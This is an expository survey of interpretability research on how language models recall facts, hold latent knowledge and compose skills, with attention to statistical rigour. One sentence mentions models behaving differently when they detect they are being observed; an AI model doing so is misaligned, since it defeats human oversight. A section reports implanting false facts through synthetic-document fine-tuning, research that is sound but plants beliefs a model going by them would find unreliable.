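3. Could a superficial cue explain it? They checked whether the answer was part of the subject's name, whether the model associated the name alone with the answer, and whether it gave the same answer when "he", "she" or "it" replaced the subject.

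They also used popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views in 2019, as a sign of what a model had probably memorised. To collect answers based on cues, they invented names that the model could not have learned facts about.

| Group | Subjects | Example from GPT-2 XL | Items for GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | real and well known | Thomas Ong is a citizen of *Singapore* | 1,322 |
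| Heuristics | invented | Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of *Ukraine* | 8,352 |
| Guesswork | real but obscure | Sonar Kollektiv originated in *Russia* | 3,282 |
| Generic text completion | from Wikipedia sentences | Benjamin later joined a number of other *clubs* | 1,000 |

PRISM required correct answers only in the exact-recall group. The record label Sonar Kollektiv actually comes from Berlin, and an invented person has no true citizenship. PRISM therefore shows what different routes look like, but it does not sort one set of correct answers by route.

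Saynova and colleagues re-examined 1,209 facts from the CounterFact dataset that GPT-2 XL had completed correctly, and which Kevin Meng and colleagues had used in 2022 to study how the model recalls facts. A superficial cue could explain 510 of the answers. For example, GPT-2 XL completed "MacApp, a product created by" with "Apple", which it also favoured without the product's name. Only about 478 answers, or 40 per cent, had a well-known subject and no detected cue. Some of those may still have been guesses, because CounterFact has only one wording for each fact, which rules out the paraphrase test.

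### Causal tracing, group by group

Meng and colleagues had introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that restores one component at a time. The experimenter adds noise to the subject's embeddings, which makes the original completion less probable, and then puts back the clean activation at one position and layer. Saynova and colleagues measured the share of the lost probability that returns:

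restored share = (P(patched) − P(noised)) / |P(clean) − P(noised)|

If the noise reduces the probability of "Singapore" from 0.6 to 0.1 and restoring the activation raises it to 0.35, the share recovered is 0.25/0.5, or 50 per cent. Dividing by the loss keeps answers with high probabilities from dominating the average.

The 2022 study found that middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject were decisive, and concluded that the model retrieves facts there. In PRISM, this pattern was clear only for exact recall. Late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most for guesswork and generic text, while no single position stood out for heuristics.

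The researchers then mixed 330 items answered by exact recall, 340 by heuristics and 330 by guessing. The middle-layer pattern appeared again in the average, although two thirds of the items did not show it when analysed separately. Someone who saw only the pooled result would have concluded that the model retrieved a fact for every item.

A second method gave a different kind of misleading average. In 2023, Mor Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the end of the prompt to earlier tokens, using correct answers from CounterFact. Blocking the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent, and blocking the other words in early layers by 45 per cent. Saynova and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2 XL separately for each group.

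| Answers tested | Fall after blocking the subject | Fall after blocking the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Correct CounterFact answers, pooled | 60% | 45% |
| Exact fact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text completion | 7% | 50% |

An equal mixture of exact recall and guesswork would produce an average fall of 60 per cent after blocking the subject, which matches neither group. Saynova and colleagues think the earlier results average over the two groups, but they could not identify the guesses in CounterFact, so the actual mixture is unknown.

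In the heuristics group, too, the average combines different effects. Blocking the subject changed almost nothing on average, but it made the answer more probable when the model relied on the wording of the prompt and slightly less probable when the model relied on the sound of a name.

The four groups differ in more than their route, so the comparison is harder to interpret. The heuristics items have invented subjects, so they show how the model uses a cue when it has nothing to recall. It may behave differently when it knows something about a real person. The filters also miss some cues. For example, GPT-2 XL apparently linked the invented Nina Schopenhauer to philosophy because of Arthur Schopenhauer. When Saynova and colleagues selected low-probability answers from each group, the end of the prompt became more important, so some differences between groups may reflect how probable the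 answers were.

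## Facts that a probe can rank correctly but the model does not say

A model may complete a sentence correctly without recalling the fact, as GPT-2 XL probably did when it named Apple as the maker of MacApp. A model may also hold a fact and still answer wrongly. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds but its answers on a given test do not reveal. To measure it, researchers need a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on the one answer the model happens to write. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) proposed such a definition and used it to compare what three language models express with what a probe can read from their activations.

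### Knowledge as a share of answer pairs

One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761. Instead of judging this one answer, Gekhman and colleagues take a set of plausible answers and check whether a score computed from the model ranks the right ones above the wrong ones. For one question and a score S, knowledge is

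K = (pairs in which S(right answer) > S(wrong answer)) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

K is 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and about 0.5 if the ranking is random. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question.

The result depends on the score. An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. It can be the probability of writing the answer, or the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. An internal score may also use activations, and here it is the output of a linear probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

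| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Model's own check | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. When answers are scored by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" outscores three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" outscores none, so K is 3/8. When the model checks the answers itself, "Volvo Buses" outscores three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" outscores two. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if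 its average K is higher by a statistically significant margin under an internal score than under every external score.

A perfect K is a weaker result than it sounds. The probe estimates the probability that each answer is right, and even "Volvo Buses" gets less than 0.5, so a probe that accepted or rejected answers at that threshold would reject all six. A rule that prefers answers sharing a word with the question would also get a perfect K here. The researchers removed questions that contain the recorded answer, but this one stayed in because it contains only "Volvo", not "Volvo Buses". The same rule might help with questions about married couples who share a surname, but would hardly help with questions about authors or record labels.

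### A thousand answers to each question

The study covered four relations from Wikidata: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. Questions about these relations usually have one clear right answer, but it is hard to guess because there are many possible answers. Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each received about 1,700 test questions. For every question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and added the recorded answer if it was missing, which happened in 64 per cent of cases. Another language model labelled the answers as right or wrong.

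The probe had a higher average K than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and relation. In relative terms, its K was higher than that of the best external score by 40 per cent on average, 57 per cent for Gemma and 14 per cent for Llama. The best external score was always the model's own check. The models could therefore recognise some right answers that they were unlikely to write. Llama's gap is small mainly because its own check worked well.

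Other external scores may detect knowledge that these ones miss. The definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external score, but the study tested only three, including a version of the writing probability adjusted for length. The gap might narrow with a better prompt for the model's own check, or widen with a better internal score than this probe. The study also used only one wording of each question.

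For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in those samples. The share was 7.2 per cent under stricter conditions, one of which was that the model had a probability below 1 per cent of writing that answer. These rankings are unlikely to be due to chance because, judging by the paper's counts, a typical question about a person's spouse had over a hundred different candidates.

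Gekhman and colleagues also tested whether the probe could improve the models' answers by choosing among the 1,000 samples.

| Method for choosing the answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step, without sampling | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Sample with the highest probability | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
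| Highest probe score, recorded answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |

Gemma had the largest gap in K, 57 per cent, but the probe improved its accuracy by only one percentage point, the smallest gain of any model. Moving the right answer from the bottom of a long list to the middle raises K considerably, but accuracy improves only if the answer reaches the top. So the gap in K doesn't mean that Gemma could answer 57 per cent more questions.

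### Whether the probe supplies the knowledge itself

The researchers trained the probe on right and wrong answers to 2,000 questions, while the external scores involved no such training. The probe's rankings may therefore partly reflect what it learned in training, which could be facts from those questions or a general cue that makes an answer look right.

The design addresses this objection, because the probe could not have memorised the test answers. The researchers trained it on one set of questions, chose its layer using a second set of about 200, and tested it on a third. For spouses, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse, because learning that A married B also reveals whom B married.

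To keep the probe from merely detecting whether the model knows about a topic, they also trained it only on questions that the model answered correctly, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model had produced for the same question. If they had used everything the model wrote, most right answers would have come from questions the model knew and most wrong ones from questions it didn't. Recognising familiar questions would not raise K anyway, because K compares answers to a single question.

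The probe may still have learned to rank likely answers higher, because the right answer in its training data was always the model's default answer and the wrong one came from random sampling. But this cannot explain the 9 per cent of questions in which the probe's top-ranked answer was one the model never wrote, since ranking by likelihood would have put such answers near the bottom.

Plausibility is a harder cue to rule out. A novel with a Norwegian title probably has a Norwegian author, and a probe could learn to favour answers that merely sound plausible for the question. It would then rank many wrong candidates low and occasionally put the right author first, even if the model had no record of who wrote the book.

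Hewitt and Liang introduced the common check with random labels in 2019. They call it a control task and use it to calculate a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The main comparison in *Inside-Out* has no control task, but the usual kind would add little there. A probe that memorised random labels for its training answers would score close to chance on new people and books, because those labels would not help with them.

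A more useful control would test whether the probe simply favors plausible answers. For example, the experimenter could replace each right answer the model never wrote with a real name, also never written by the model, from another question and count how often the probe puts that name first. The experimenter could also train a classifier on only the text of the question and answer. If it ranked the answers as well as the probe did, the result would not depend on anything specific to the model's activations.

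### Descriptions that come from the describing model

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first posted in 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues made a text-only comparison of this kind for methods that describe activations in words. They tested Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), which trains one model to answer questions about another's activations. If the describing model receives the target model's activations for "United States" and names the dollar as the currency, the target model may have retrieved that fact, or the describing model may have recognised the country and supplied the currency itself.

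On six kinds of facts, LIT was correct 64 per cent of the time with Llama 3 8B and Patchscopes 38 per cent. The same model also scored 64 per cent from the original text alone, without activations. With Ministral 8B, the text alone gave 68 per cent, compared with 61 for LIT and 27 for Patchscopes. A good score on these tests is therefore not evidence that a description reveals more than the input text.

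Li and colleagues tested whether descriptions could reveal more by training target models on facts about invented people that the describing model had not learned. When the facts matched what the people's names suggested, LIT gave the right country in 72 per cent of cases. When the researchers shuffled the facts so that the names were no guide, it was right in 3 per cent. When the countries, foods and other attributes were invented too, both methods scored zero, although the target model had learned the facts. This may be partly because the describing model could not produce names it had never encountered, but it still failed to report what the target had learned.

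The researchers also taught the invented facts to the describing model but not to the target. A faithful description should then have contained none of them, yet LIT answered correctly 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute. Guessing explains some of these correct answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values.

In the two-hop questions, Patchscopes decoded "John Lennon" although the model answered wrongly. The name came from a second run, using a model that can itself name the performer of "Imagine". If the activation inserted into that run represented only the song, the second run could have supplied the performer. Decoding "Lennon" is therefore not conclusive evidence that the original run had identified him.

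### Readable information and its effect on behaviour

A model may not use a fact even if an activation contains it. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared probes with the models' answers on questions about phrases such as "alleged thief". If a runner set a new record, the runner set a record, but if police arrested an alleged thief, they did not necessarily arrest a thief. Probes beat a random baseline in all four model families, while the scores for the models' answers varied widely. On one test, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100 and the instruction-tuned version scored 18.

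Dhar and colleagues conclude that models represent how such phrases combine but do not reliably express it, and they acknowledge that probes cannot show whether a model uses the information. Their behavioural scores also need caution, because three different models scored exactly 78.49 on that test and five scored exactly 33.33 on another. A model that always gives the same answer on a balanced yes-or-no test gets 33.33 on their measure, weighted F1. Some of the high scores may have the same cause, if they come from a test where one answer is usually right. The fall from 78 to 18 is therefore not good evidence that the tuned model stopped using an ability the basic model had used.

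An intervention is a more direct test. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, moves through a small maze drawn in text. The model must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it writes out its reasoning before each move. In three cases, it chose to move into a wall, although it correctly reported in a separate query that the wall blocked that direction.

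The researchers used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and past choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They then defined the belief-action gap as the value the model gives up by not taking the best action under that estimate:

gap = highest expected value of any action − expected value of the chosen action

After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27, meaning that the model's choices had become more consistent with the estimated position. But that position had become harder to read, as the probe's accuracy in naming it exactly on held-out states fell from 35 to 13 per cent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the estimated values predicted only 29 per cent of held-out actions before reasoning and 45 per cent after it, when guessing among four directions would give 25 per cent.

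Okcu and colleagues then looked for a place in the activations where they could change the model's choice. A classifier used the activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far to predict how strongly the model favoured one action over the others. The correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on the length of the reasoning. They edited the activations at these tokens and, in a separate experiment, changed the text.

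| Change | Cases in which the model switched to the intended action |
|---|---|
| Adding a direction associated with that action | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small part of the activations with values from another decision | 0% |
| Replacing all the activations at these tokens, in the best layer | 20.8% |
| Adding a sentence that calls the second-choice action correct | 62.5–100%, depending on how strongly the model favoured its first choice |

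The targeted edits were no better than a random one at changing which action the model chose, even though the classifier worked well at the same tokens. But the classifier predicted how decisive the model was, so it is not very surprising that those tokens were a poor place to control its choice of action. A closer test would alter the decisiveness signal and check whether the model became more or less decisive.

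The earlier reasoning also remained in the prompt, so the model could have recovered its original choice from there, much as backup heads compensate for a missing component. Okcu and colleagues say their results do not show that the information is causally unused.

### When to say that a model knows or believes something

K is a definition of knowledge designed for measurement, and it is weaker than what people usually mean by the word. It does not require the model to act on a fact, and Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test related facts. For example, someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should also know that Paris is in France.

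Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe a more demanding proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein. To count as a belief, an internal representation should generally be accurate, be coherent with the model's other representations, work the same way across topics, and guide what the model does. The correct answers that the model did not write in *Inside-Out* may meet the accuracy standard, but they did not guide the model's answers in that test.

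There are good reasons to look inside language models. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is much less behavioural evidence about these models than about humans, but that researchers have complete access to their internals. Different internal processes can also produce the same answers, so behaviour alone may not show which process a model used. However, Goldstein and Levinstein consider it unclear whether the representations of truth found so far guide behaviour.

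Friedman and Duede argue that current internal methods are too fragile and coarse to identify beliefs. A probe trained on true and false statements might instead detect what experts widely believe, because true statements and widely believed ones are nearly always the same. One such probe from 2023 failed on negated statements. Later work found representations of truth that generalise better, at least in large models, so the failure on negation may be temporary.

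Friedman and Duede's main objection is that a probe cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. An engineer who designs a bridge for the worst storm in a thousand years accepts, for practical purposes, that such a storm will come, but she doesn't believe it will. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A representation that affects the model's output across many subjects could be either. To tell them apart, Friedman and Duede would vary the evidence and the stakes and observe the model's behaviour.

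They call for severe tests, which a system without the tested property would almost certainly fail. To test whether a model knows that Volvo made the B58 bus, an experimenter could ask it which company's archive holds the B58's design drawings, or have it sort a list of buses by maker. A model that knows the fact should do well on a varied set of such tasks even if it says "BMW" when asked directly, as long as the word "Volvo" does not give the answer away.

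This is a convincing case against inferring belief from a probe alone, but behavioural tests cannot establish belief conclusively either. In one example from the philosophers Friedman and Duede, models changed both their stated opinions and their choices after reading or debating. They point out that one can describe this result without attributing beliefs to the models. They also recognise that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it, a problem for which internal evidence could be especially useful. They think behaviour should come first, but they do not reject internal evidence.

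### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can combine the two kinds of evidence by teaching a model something false and testing how deeply the model adopts it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The paper compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, a direct edit to the weights associated with the fact, and fine-tuning on 40,000 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true.

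They looked for three signs of belief:

- Generality: the model uses the fact in tasks that do not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the fact when told that its training included something false, when asked to find errors in a text, and when another model argues against it over four turns.
- Internal representation: probes and related tools find that the implanted claim resembles true statements in the model's activations.

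Direct editing did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks about as readily as models fine-tuned on documents, so a test of generality alone would have suggested that both believed it. But under pressure the prompted models often abandoned the claim, and their activations for it still differed from those for genuine knowledge. The fine-tuned models mostly kept to the claim, and their activations for it resembled those for true statements.

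Claims that contradict basic science were an exception. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The activations for such claims also differed from those for genuine knowledge. Relying on a claim in one context and rejecting it in another is close to what Friedman and Duede mean by acceptance.

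The three results together are stronger evidence than a probe alone because any other explanation has to fit all of them. If the fine-tuned models had only been answering as if their documents were true, telling them to say what they "actually believe" should have changed their answers, but for most facts it had little effect.

Robustness is an ambiguous sign of belief. In the debates, the opposing model pointed out real contradictions, and a belief that responds to evidence should sometimes change when contradicted. A model that never changes its answer may be repeating its training rather than responding to the argument. But Slocum and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models often defended the false fact with supporting details from the documents, so they had at least learned reasons for it.

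A language model judged whether each response fitted the false or the true version, and the scores leave out ambiguous responses. The original model already favoured many of the false versions of events that happened after its training data ended, because the real events had been surprising. Agreement with those claims after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning implanted them.

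*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents that treated a fact as true, with the fact itself supplied in a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting belief gave way more easily under several turns of push-back than one trained directly into the weights.

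## Separately learned skills that fail together, and the need for separate data

Fine-tuning on documents teaches a model by changing its weights, but a soft prompt can teach it a task without changing them. The experimenter places new vectors before the input, where the embeddings of ordinary words would go, and trains only those vectors until the model performs the task. The trained vectors work like a written instruction, except that they need not correspond to any words.

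*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught models several skills in this way and then asked for two at once. The problem resembles a two-hop question that a model gets wrong even though it knows both facts. But here the researchers had created both skills, so they knew that no training example had combined them. They also told the model which skills to use and in what order.

### Two operations on a string of digits

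Each skill is a block of 20 vectors. One skill moves the first digit of a string to the end, so that 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits in pairs, which turns 66473782 into 66747328. A model that receives both blocks, followed by 26647378, should answer 66747328.

The researchers built six such digit skills for three Qwen2.5 models and Gemma-3-1B. All four models had learned seven simple digit operations, such as reversing a string, in an earlier round of training. The researchers trained each new skill together with some of these older operations but never with another new skill. In a separate experiment, the skills edited records, for instance by abbreviating a person's given name or doubling a total.

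| Task and model | Both skills in one call | One skill per call, two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.4% | 100% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Digits, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 88.2% |
| Digits, Gemma-3-1B | 2.7% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.6% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.1% | 100% |
| Records, Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 99.0% |

Average accuracy was at most 7.6 per cent in one call and at least 88.2 per cent in two calls. The 88.2 per cent figure includes a training run in which one of the skills had failed, and it rises to 98.1 per cent without that run.

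Using two calls changes more than the number of skills in each prompt. The model processes the problem twice and reads the intermediate string as ordinary text, much as it would after writing out a step of reasoning. For the digit tasks, two calls also used 58 prompt tokens instead of 49 and took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. The comparison shows that each skill works on the input it receives, including the other skill's output, but not how much of the loss comes from putting two blocks side by side.

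A closer comparison paired the new digit skills with the older operations. Median accuracy in one call was 100 per cent on every model, whichever operation came first, so these models can carry out two operations in one call. But the older operations differ from the new skills in two ways. The models learned them by ordinary training, and the training for each new skill included them. Either difference could explain the success.

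The wrong answers do not point to a common cause. In the digit tasks, the models gave the result of the second skill alone in 9 to 12 per cent of outputs and that of the first alone in at most 5 per cent, but more than half of the outputs matched no simple error. The record tasks showed the reverse pattern, with the earlier edit appearing in 60 to 72 per cent of outputs and the later one in only 10 to 30 per cent.

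### What "A present" measures

The researchers measured how often the first digit skill, A, survived by counting outputs that showed its effect. For an input x and a second skill B, an output counted as "A present" if it was either A(x) or B(A(x)). In the example, 66473782 and 66747328 both count, but 62463787 does not because it results from swapping alone.

This score describes only what the model wrote, and the researchers state that "A present" does not establish an internal representation of A(x). A model can output 66747328 without ever representing 66473782, because the two operations together amount to a single rearrangement, in which the third digit of the input goes to the first place, the second stays where it is, the fifth goes to the third place, and so on. A model that writes one digit at a time could copy each digit straight to its final place. An output without A's effect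 is equally ambiguous, since the model may have computed the shifted string and failed to use it.

The score is still useful for comparing prompts. Transformers track each token's position in the text, and the researchers could suppress a skill by leaving a gap of 20 empty positions between its block and the digits. Of 66 trained digit skills, all worked at least 80 per cent of the time without the gap, and 63 worked less than 20 per cent of the time with it. A skill can therefore fail without a second skill being involved.

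The researchers then retrained the skills with random vectors or neutral words inserted into half of the training prompts. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, all 18 retrained skills still worked with 20 random vectors in the prompt, but adding a second trained skill suppressed the first in 73 of 81 combinations. The first skill worked in all 81 when the second was replaced with random vectors of the same number and individual lengths, so the size of the trained block cannot explain the loss on this model. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave similar results. On the other two models, the matched random vectors often did harm too, so the comparison was less informative.

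### Replacing a partner with another that does the same thing

If the blocks fail together because they were trained separately, training them together should help. The researchers retrained each skill alongside other learned blocks, which they kept frozen. Median accuracy rose to 98.0 per cent on Qwen2.5-0.5B and 95.3 per cent on Qwen2.5-1.5B with the partners used in this training, but it was zero on both models with operations held out of the training.

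They then replaced each familiar partner with a new block that performed the same operation. Every new block was at least 90 per cent accurate on its own, but with the replacements, median accuracy fell from 98.0 to 12.7 per cent on the smaller model and from 95.3 to 0.5 per cent on the larger one. All the blocks for an operation had started from the same vectors and differed only in their training examples.

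The models had apparently learned to work with particular blocks rather than with "swapping pairs" in general. This test covered two models and one training recipe, and the researchers added it after seeing other results. But the drop is too large for the 98 per cent to reflect a general ability to combine the two operations. Testing the same partner blocks on new strings of digits would not have revealed this.

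### Transplants that work and explanations that don't

The researchers next looked for the cause inside the models. They took 30 cases from the three smaller models in which the first skill's effect had disappeared from the output. Each case was one ordered pair of skills from one training run. They patched the activations at the input digits, the equals sign after them, or both, using activations from a run in which the first skill still worked. In 19 of the 30 cases, this raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. In 18 of those 19, accuracy was also at least 10 points higher than with a patch from a run with the wrong first skill.

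The restored answers do not show what had gone wrong. In 12 of the 19 cases, the patch came from a run whose own answer determines the answer to the failed question. Suppose the model should shift 26647378 one place to the right, giving 82664737, and then write 1 for every even digit and 0 for every odd one. The right answer is 11111000. The source run could apply the same shift and then an older operation that writes 0 for even and 1 for odd, giving 00000111. Its activations may therefore contain a nearly finished answer, and the model would only have to swap the zeros and ones.

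Even a patch that supplies only A(x) could bypass the original fault. Typing the right subtotal into a spreadsheet corrects the total, whichever earlier cell contained the mistake. Similarly, correct activations in layer 15 may repair the answer whether the fault arose in layer 3 or layer 12.

Removing components did not provide the missing evidence. The researchers used probes to select up to 256 coordinates at the equals sign from which they could read the first skill's result. When they replaced these values with averages while the skill was working alone, its accuracy did not change in any of 32 cases. Either the skill did not need those values, or the model also had the information elsewhere.

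Another test prevented later tokens from attending to the second skill's block. If that block was interfering, the first skill might have recovered, but its effect remained absent in all 22 cases. This does not rule out interference, because the second block's tokens kept their positions. The model was in effect processing the first skill, a gap of 20 positions and then the digits, and such a gap suppresses most skills by itself. When the researchers prevented this attention only in early layers, none of the 22 cases met their criteria for recovery.

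The researchers also looked for a small group of attention heads that read the first skill's block. In a few cases, removing such a group disabled the skill. But when they inserted the empty gap, the skill's effect almost vanished from the output, even though those heads still gave the block at least 97 per cent of their usual attention. Patching in the heads' outputs from a working run raised accuracy by less than one point.

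The failures could have different causes in different pairs, or one cause spread over many components. The researchers do not claim to have shown either.

### One set to choose, another to report

For each case in the transplant experiment, the researchers could choose among many combinations of source run, position and layer. They chose the combination using 300 strings of digits and measured its effect on 500 others.

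The 300 strings are the selection set and the 500 are the report set. Without this separation, the best setting looks better than it is. Suppose that patching has no effect in any of 30 layers, but each measured result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the 30 results vary independently, the best one will on average show a gain of about 4 points. On new strings, the same layer will on average show no gain.

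Some interventions need more than two sets of prompts. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), researchers screened attention heads on one set and ranked the remaining heads on another. They then fixed the selection, calculated replacement values for those heads on a third set, and measured the effect on a fourth, which used other names and sentence templates. If they had calculated the replacement values on the test prompts, the intervention could have worked unusually well on those prompts, even though the selection of heads was already fixed.

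*ObserverBench* (2026) reports a positive result with this method. The researchers ranked 784 heads by attention, ablated the top 32 one at a time and kept eight. On 256 new prompts, removing those eight lowered the model's preference for the right answer much more than removing eight control heads did. The researchers chose controls from the same layers with similar output size and low attention to the target, without looking at the effects of removing them.

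A report set is a fair test only of choices the experimenter made before opening it. The researchers who studied the digit skills settled some rules for choosing and interpreting transplants after initial runs, so they call the 19 successes exploratory. In a later experiment on repairing failed pairs, they chose the training speed using some of the same pairs they reported results on, and they acknowledge that this was not a held-out choice.

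### Letting the random baseline search too

A random control can be too weak even when the data are separate. An experimenter may try a direction in 32 layers, find that it changes the answer most in layer 20, and compare it with a random direction there. This comparison favors the real direction, because its result is the best of 32 tries and the random direction was tried only once.

Suppose the real direction raises accuracy by 11 points in its best layer, while random directions in that layer average 1 point. The experimenter then tests 100 random directions in every layer and records the best result for each. If 30 of them gain at least 11 points in some layer, the original result is unremarkable, because random directions often do just as well when their best layer is also selected.

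The transplant study shows how much the baseline matters. To find a location that might explain many failures, the researchers chose one source, position and layer for each model. They tested these settings on 39 cases, including nine from the 7-billion-parameter model, by measuring how strongly the patch favoured the right first digit. The patch beat every control at the same position in 17 cases, but it beat the controls from all positions and layers in only seven of those 17.

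This comparison may be too harsh on the real patch, which had to stay where it was, while the best control could come from a different place in each case. But it agrees with a result from the three smaller models, where the settings that worked best across all cases matched the best settings for the individual case in only 4 of 30 cases. The failed computations could often make use of a working state, but the researchers did not find a common place where it was needed.

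A permutation test can build the search into the baseline. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), researchers searched 32 layers for the one where a language model uses information about people's demographic identity. For each layer ℓ, they calculated a statistic t(ℓ), which compares the patch's effect with that of a control patch in a random layer. They then randomly reversed the sign of these differences, using the same reversals in every layer, and recorded the highest t each time:

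p = share of reversals in which max t\*(ℓ) ≥ max t(ℓ)

Here t\* is the statistic after the reversal. If the patch does no better than the control, reversing the signs should make no systematic difference. The best observed statistic therefore has to exceed the best statistics from many searches through chance results. The researchers report that they would have chosen three wrong locations if they had relied on average effects without correcting for this search and for related test items.

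When the experimenter trains a direction instead of choosing a layer, the baseline can repeat the training. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compares two baselines. One is a random direction with the statistical properties of ordinary activations. The other is a direction found by shuffling the labels and running the complete fitting procedure again. The paper treats the second as the stricter test because it shows how large an effect the procedure can produce from meaningless labels.

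*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) goes further by replacing the model itself with a network of the same design and random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study whose uncorrected statistics appeared to show activity in a dead fish. If a method finds an equally convincing explanation in the random network, its explanation of the trained model is weak evidence of what that model learned. The paper calls passing such a test a low bar. Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction in GPT-2 failed a test of this kind, because they could find a similar direction in a layer with random weights.

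Training a direction for maximum effect can also inflate the result in a way that new prompts do not correct. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives this for small changes. Let M be a matrix that summarises the average effect of patching along every direction, and let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be its eigenvalues, from largest to smallest. They are the effects along a particular set of perpendicular directions. Then:

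effect of one direction d = dᵀMd ≤ λ₁

effect of patching the whole activation = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D

where d has length 1 and D is the number of dimensions. If the eigenvalues are 3, −0.5 and −1, patching the whole activation has an effect of 1.5, but training will find the direction with an effect of 3. That effect may be just as large on held-out prompts. It is real, but it leaves out the parts of the activation that normally work against it. The inflation is not inevitable. In one version of the name-completion task, even the most effective direction fell short of the total effect in every model tested.

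### Checking the results while the tests are running

Experimenters often look at early results, stop when the evidence seems strong enough, or run more tests of the kind that just failed. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number and type of tests in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts statistical methods to produce intervals that remain valid in these cases.

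The experimenter first states which prompts and which interventions the claim covers, and how often each should count. The quantity to estimate, θ, is the average score over that population, with every score between 0 and 1. After n tests fixed in advance, an interval that is wrong with probability at most δ is

average score ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For 2,000 tests and δ = 0.05, this gives a margin of about 0.030. To allow for checking after every test, Asiaee divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points by replacing δ with

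δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These values add up to δ over all n. Allowing testing to stop at any time widens the margin after 2,000 tests to about 0.070. A more elaborate method narrows the interval when the scores vary little. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, it reduced the margin to about 0.005.

Concentrating on likely failures creates a different problem, because the tests no longer represent the stated population. Suppose that 10 per cent of the interventions are hard and the explanation fails half of them, while it fails 2 per cent of the easy ones. The true failure rate is 6.8 per cent. If the experimenter notices this and makes half of the tests hard, the plain average will be 26 per cent. Asiaee's method multiplies each score by a weight:

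weight = frequency in the stated population / frequency in the tests

A hard test gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and an easy one 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 1.8 = 0.068, the true rate. To keep any weight from becoming very large, the method always draws a fixed share of the tests from the original population. The experimenter can change this mixture in response to earlier results, but only before seeing the next score.

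Sampling that favours influential units doesn't always save time. In one of Asiaee's experiments, it took 131 tests to establish at least 90 per cent agreement between a small image classifier and a simplified version of it, compared with 64 tests when the sampling didn't favour those units.

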